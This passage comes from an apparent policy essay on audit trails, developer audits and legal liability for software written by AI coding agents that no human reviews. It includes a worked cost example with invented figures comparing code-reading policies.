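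Bengio and colleagues write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. They cite the AI Act as an example, which overstates what it requires. Article 12 requires automatic logs, but it doesn't mention protection against tampering and sets no minimum contents for most systems. The consensus is not a legal document, so a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring its principles.

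Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. These audits concern the company that makes the model, so they shouldn't be expected to explain a customer's software. To judge whether a developer kept its own safety rules, an auditor would need the rules in force at the time, the test results and incident records they refer to, and evidence of who decided to release a model. The customer's specification, merge policy and approvals would be in the customer's archive, which the developer's auditor has no reason to open.

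The two kinds of audit could overlap on the steps that a provider runs for its customers. If a provider compacts contexts on its own servers, only the provider's auditor may be able to check what the compaction removes. Access matters as much as independence, as the METR investigation showed when OpenAI set the scope and could redact the report.

### Whether liability for outcomes is enough

Stanford Law School's essay on unreviewed software factories finds gaps in liability, disclosure and contracts. It is unclear who is liable when agent-written code fails in a way that no human saw, since the law has rested on the assumption that someone looked at the work. Disclosure doesn't help customers much, because no standard defines a good enough satisfaction score and buyers can't tell whether the coding and testing agents share blind spots. Vendors still sell unreviewed software "as is", under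 contracts with the same disclaimers they used when teams of engineers read every line.

The essay suggests a new kind of warranty, tied to scenario coverage and satisfaction scores instead of human inspection. It reports that no known vendor offers one. Insurers have no category for such software, and investors would see the warranty as taking on extra liability.

The opposing view is that liability needn't depend on whether anyone read the code. If a company pays for the harm its software does, it has a reason to choose whatever precautions work best, and reading may not be among them. Seemann comes close to this view when he argues that an automated process only has to be better than the human one. Some laws already work this way. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make the manufacturer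 liable for harm from a defect without proof of carelessness, whether or not anyone read the code.

An example with invented figures shows why this is attractive. Suppose bad changes cost a shop and its customers $200,000 a year, and $150,000 of that comes from the 500 changes that affect payments or permissions. Suppose also that readers notice 60% of problems, take 27 minutes per change and cost $100 an hour.

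| Policy | Cost of reading | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 10,000 changes | $450,000 | $120,000 |
| Read the 500 sensitive changes | $22,500 | $90,000 |
| Read nothing | $0 | $0 |

A law requiring people to read everything would waste money here. If a shop had to pay for all the harm, it would choose to read the sensitive changes even if no law required it.

The argument weakens when the shop doesn't pay for all the harm. If only one duplicate charge in five leads to a refund, reading the sensitive changes saves the shop $18,000 and costs it $22,500, so it stops reading them even though customers lose far more. Disclaimers have the same effect, and so does bankruptcy if the damage exceeds what the company owns. The EU's product rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses such as duplicate charges, and compensation can't undo an injury such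 as a radiation overdose.

Liability for outcomes also depends on records. A customer has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but most of the evidence is in the company's archive, so EU rules let courts order disclosure and presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If companies are left free not to read their code, they should therefore be required to keep good records of how they made it. A separate duty to read the code makes most sense for changes that could cause irreversible harm, or harm that the people affected are unlikely to discover.
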